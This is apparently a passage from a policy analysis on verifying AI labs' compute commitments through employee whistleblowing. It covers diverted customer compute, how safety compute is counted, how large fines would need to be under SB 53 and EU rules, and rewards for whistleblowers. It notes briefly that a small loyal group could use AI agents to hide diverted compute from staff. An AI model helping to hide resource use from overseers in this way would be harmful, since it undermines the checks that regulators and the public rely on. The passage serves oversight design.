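Employees could plausibly expose a lab that diverts compute from customers. If the hypothetical lab had to spend 70 percent of its compute on customers and secretly spent only 60, it would be diverting 72 million H100-hours a month, or 100,000 H100s running around the clock. Cluster engineers would see the chips being reassigned, and research teams that had been short of compute would suddenly have plenty. Employees could report this without judging anyone's intentions. The main weakness is that a small, loyal group could direct enough AI agents to use the extra chips.

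Hearing from employees works less well for checking the share of compute that goes to safety. Staff can expose a lab that gives its safety team too little compute, as OpenAI's staff did, or one that relabels an obvious product experiment as safety work. They are unlikely to report mixed work that has gradually come to be counted as safety, because many will sincerely believe it should be. Interviews would not settle whether the honesty run counts as safety, because the alignment researcher and the product manager could truthfully give different answers.

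The penalties would also have to be far larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. If a lab of Anthropic's size cheated by one percentage point of its R&D compute, worth about $65 million a quarter, and had a 34 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $190 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue could reach that for a company with revenue above about $6.4 billion. This assumes that one honest interview leads to a proven case, but a court would also want the job logs, which someone would have had to preserve.

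Harsh penalties can also keep people from reporting. An engineer who labelled the jobs herself may fear being blamed, and most research staff own shares that would lose value in a scandal. A regulator could offer leniency or payment to those who come forward early. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in larger cases, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward.

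Employee testimony would be more useful under the AI Futures Project's rule for safety compute, which lets a lab count nearly any research it publishes. A researcher may not be able to say whether her project was really safety research, but she knows whether the results were published and whether her manager asked her to leave the best part out of the paper.
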